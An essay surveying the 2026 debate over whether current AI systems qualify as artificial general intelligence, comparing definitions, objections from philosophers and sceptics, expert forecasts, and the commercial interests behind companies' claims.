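As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the argument, general intelligence requires breadth (ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman abilities. The four researchers described three levels of evidence. The first is passing the Turing test. The second includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several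 fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They said the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude almost all people.

They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models confidently state falsehoods. | People also have false memories and biases. |
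| Models have no body. | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. |
| Models have no goals of their own. | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent. |
| Models have no model of the world. | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. |
| Models need far more data than children. | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took a year. |

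The last answer is correct about skill, but Chollet would say that the master who took a year is the more intelligent of the two. Chollet agrees with Eddy Chen and colleagues that models need enormous amounts of training data, but they disagree about whether this matters.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 a month after the article appeared, and for several months sceptics could cite its games as evidence that models lacked a kind of flexible thinking that people had. They have had much less reason to do so since September. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have also made the case for the second level stronger than it was when the article appeared.

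### Objections to the argument

In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that the article first defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If people set the standard, asking for everything people can do is not obviously biased. Will Conner adds that the article deals with goals too quickly. One could reasonably hold that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and the example of an oracle only shows that *some* kind of intelligence can do without them.

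The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that a huge look-up table could in principle give a sensible reply to anything anyone typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We judge people's intelligence by their behaviour because we know they produce that behaviour in roughly the way we do. If we learned that a student had used a phone in an exam, we would reasonably stop treating the answers as evidence of ability.

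Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence, although Maudlin is right that it can't be the definition. If only ten words would make sense at each point in a 100-word question, a table with a reply to every possible question would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is vastly smaller than that table, so it must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin answers that the size of the table was never the point, and he cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be small. But this second reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to show.

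Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature. Vannacci argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, but we know that language models work by statistical prediction of tokens, and this explains their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, because everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. We can also know that training rewards prediction without knowing how a trained network predicts, just as we can know about natural selection without knowing how people do algebra.

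The longest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They say that Eddy Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI, which originally required robust performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that good test scores don't demonstrate such robustness. Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was incomplete or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers, even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

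This is a real weakness, but the researchers discovered it by comparing behaviour, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards for AGI, although that definition depends only on the rewards a system earns, not on how it earns them. They discount AI solutions to Erdős problems because some of these problems are merely obscure. That was fair about some early examples, but the unit distance problem was famous and many good mathematicians had failed to solve it.

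Others doubt that the question has one answer. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to AGI, and treats human-level intelligence as a complex mix of abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system functions and not on what it is made of. More test results will probably not persuade readers who reject that theory.

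### Verdicts under other definitions

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already reached a conclusion similar to that of Eddy Chen and colleagues. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for almost any calculation. We now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Their criterion was generality, which they thought AI had already achieved despite its many faults. AI has since improved, as one would expect from the comparison, but that doesn't show that generality is the right criterion. Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a full set of adult abilities, later gave GPT-4 a score of only 27 percent.

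Shane Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His minimal AGI sounds much like what Eddy Chen and colleagues say we already have. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues allow a generally intelligent system to be bad at some things, whereas a system with a serious weakness at something most people find easy would presumably fail Legg's definition.

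Demis Hassabis, who runs the company Legg co-founded, uses AGI to mean something closer to Legg's full version, and would test for it with the Einstein test. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expects it within two to three years. This is a little sooner than Legg's figures suggest. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow three to six years later, between 2030 and 2033.

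Hassabis thinks that current systems still lack several important abilities. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* expresses doubt that researchers will solve such longstanding problems soon. It suggests forecasting them separately, and mentions continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and the generation of creative ideas. If each of these five had an independent 80 percent chance of being solved by some date, the chance that all five would be solved by then would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But the chances probably aren't independent, because a system that got much better at AI research might help to solve all five.

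In the August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and says that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, which can't explain their answers either. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, and a psychologist found that he stopped when he saw people relax at the right number, so his correct answers depended on the questioner. A similar check on an AI system would be to test whether it still succeeds when nobody in the conversation knows the answer, as was the case with the open problems that AI has solved.

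The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question, telling Scientific American in 2024 that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". In her view, different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Her claim is about the concept of general intelligence, so no result since 2024 refutes it. But a machine that excelled at both learning and planning would show that the conflict between them can be avoided.

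At the sceptical extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that engineers would have to model to produce it. The essay dates from October, when current systems already existed. But the argument seems to depend on engineers having to be able to model a mind before they can build one. Training has produced systems that find proofs, even though nobody had a mathematical model of how people find them. According to the essay, recent audits of testing methods also undermine the evidence for progress. That may be true of many test scores, but it hardly affects a proof that anyone can check by computer.

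### One claim, six definitions

Aguilera Briones uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording of the claim is his own reconstruction of a common argument.

| Basis of the definition | Is the claim established? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | The claim uses this standard |
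| Economic value | Undetermined | It needs evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of performance and generality | No | Google DeepMind had rated the systems as only "Emerging" |
| Profile of human abilities | No | The systems had severe gaps, especially in long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | No | The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24 percent |
| No single definition | No verdict | This position rejects the yes-or-no question |

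The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines an easy test with a demanding comparison. The test is easy because supporters can choose which tasks count towards "many cognitive tasks". The comparison with "a well-educated adult" suggests the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but their standard requires a system to match such an adult across all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true until its supporters say which definition they mean.

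Some of these conclusions quickly became outdated. The one about learning efficiency was based on a contest score that the next year's winner far surpassed, so anyone who still denies that current systems are intelligent because they learn inefficiently needs different evidence, such as how much practice the systems had beforehand. The score of zero for long-term memory is a better reason not to call them intelligent, because models still depend largely on saved text to remember what they have learned.

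Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says independent people should repeat the exercise. His table also has no row for creating new knowledge or for reasoning from first principles. Deutsch's and Hassabis's criteria would each need one, and much of the most impressive evidence from 2026 would belong in those rows.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Comparing what people expect a system to do is one way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. If two people would predict the same result on every test but only one of them calls the system "AGI", they disagree about what the term means. Eddy Chen and colleagues could accept everything Chollet says about how much data a model needs without changing their conclusion. Gopnik could agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about every task a chatbot can do and still reject their conclusion.

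Quattrociocchi and colleagues do disagree with the optimists about facts. They predict that models which do well in tests will become unreliable when conditions change slightly, and experimenters can check this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies perhaps the central question in forecasting as whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods or will need fundamentally new ones. One reason to doubt that scaling will be enough is that developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. This question is only partly factual, because people can measure whether progress continues but can't say whether it is leading to AGI without a definition of AGI.

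People also confuse the two kinds of disagreement. Someone who says that a model merely recombines what it has read may mean that it will fail on truly new problems, or that its successes don't count as intelligence. The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence against the first claim but have no bearing on the second.

### Who has changed their mind

Many of the recent changes of mind concern when advanced AI will arrive. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that AI is speeding up research and that experts have moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated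 it too. Todd now thinks his own March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 was too cautious, although critics had accused it of repeating company hype.

A few people have changed their view of current systems. At the end of 2025, Duraisamy (2026) drafted a sceptic's guide to the coming year. By February, after reading the Nature article and being amazed by some recent models, he had cut it down and retitled it *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. He uses "jagged" to concede that the systems' abilities are uneven. It is much harder to find anyone who has changed their definition of intelligence because of a test result, perhaps because test results cannot refute definitions.

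Larger groups of experts change their views slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered twice, nine months apart, the average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

### What the companies have at stake

Several of the most confident statements come from people who sell AI. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips, gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. The same month, Google DeepMind declared that AGI was close and opened an institute to debate what should follow, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind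 Institute* (2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that a kind of AGI might already exist, because Claude could write code about as well as the company's best engineers. Anthropic sells coding tools, and *Pathways to AGI* warns that companies tend to define AGI by whatever their own models do best.

A company can also have reasons to say that AGI has not arrived. Until April 2026, Microsoft had a reason to resist the label because AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI. Critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus has written six books about AI and cognitive science, and a scholar known for doubting the technology would be embarrassed to be wrong.

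Company leaders can be right even though they have an interest in the answer. In Todd's comparison, they were only slightly too optimistic, and someone who had expected their six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. That record is a good reason to take them seriously about what their next models will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether to call those models AGI, because no later event will show that they used the word correctly.
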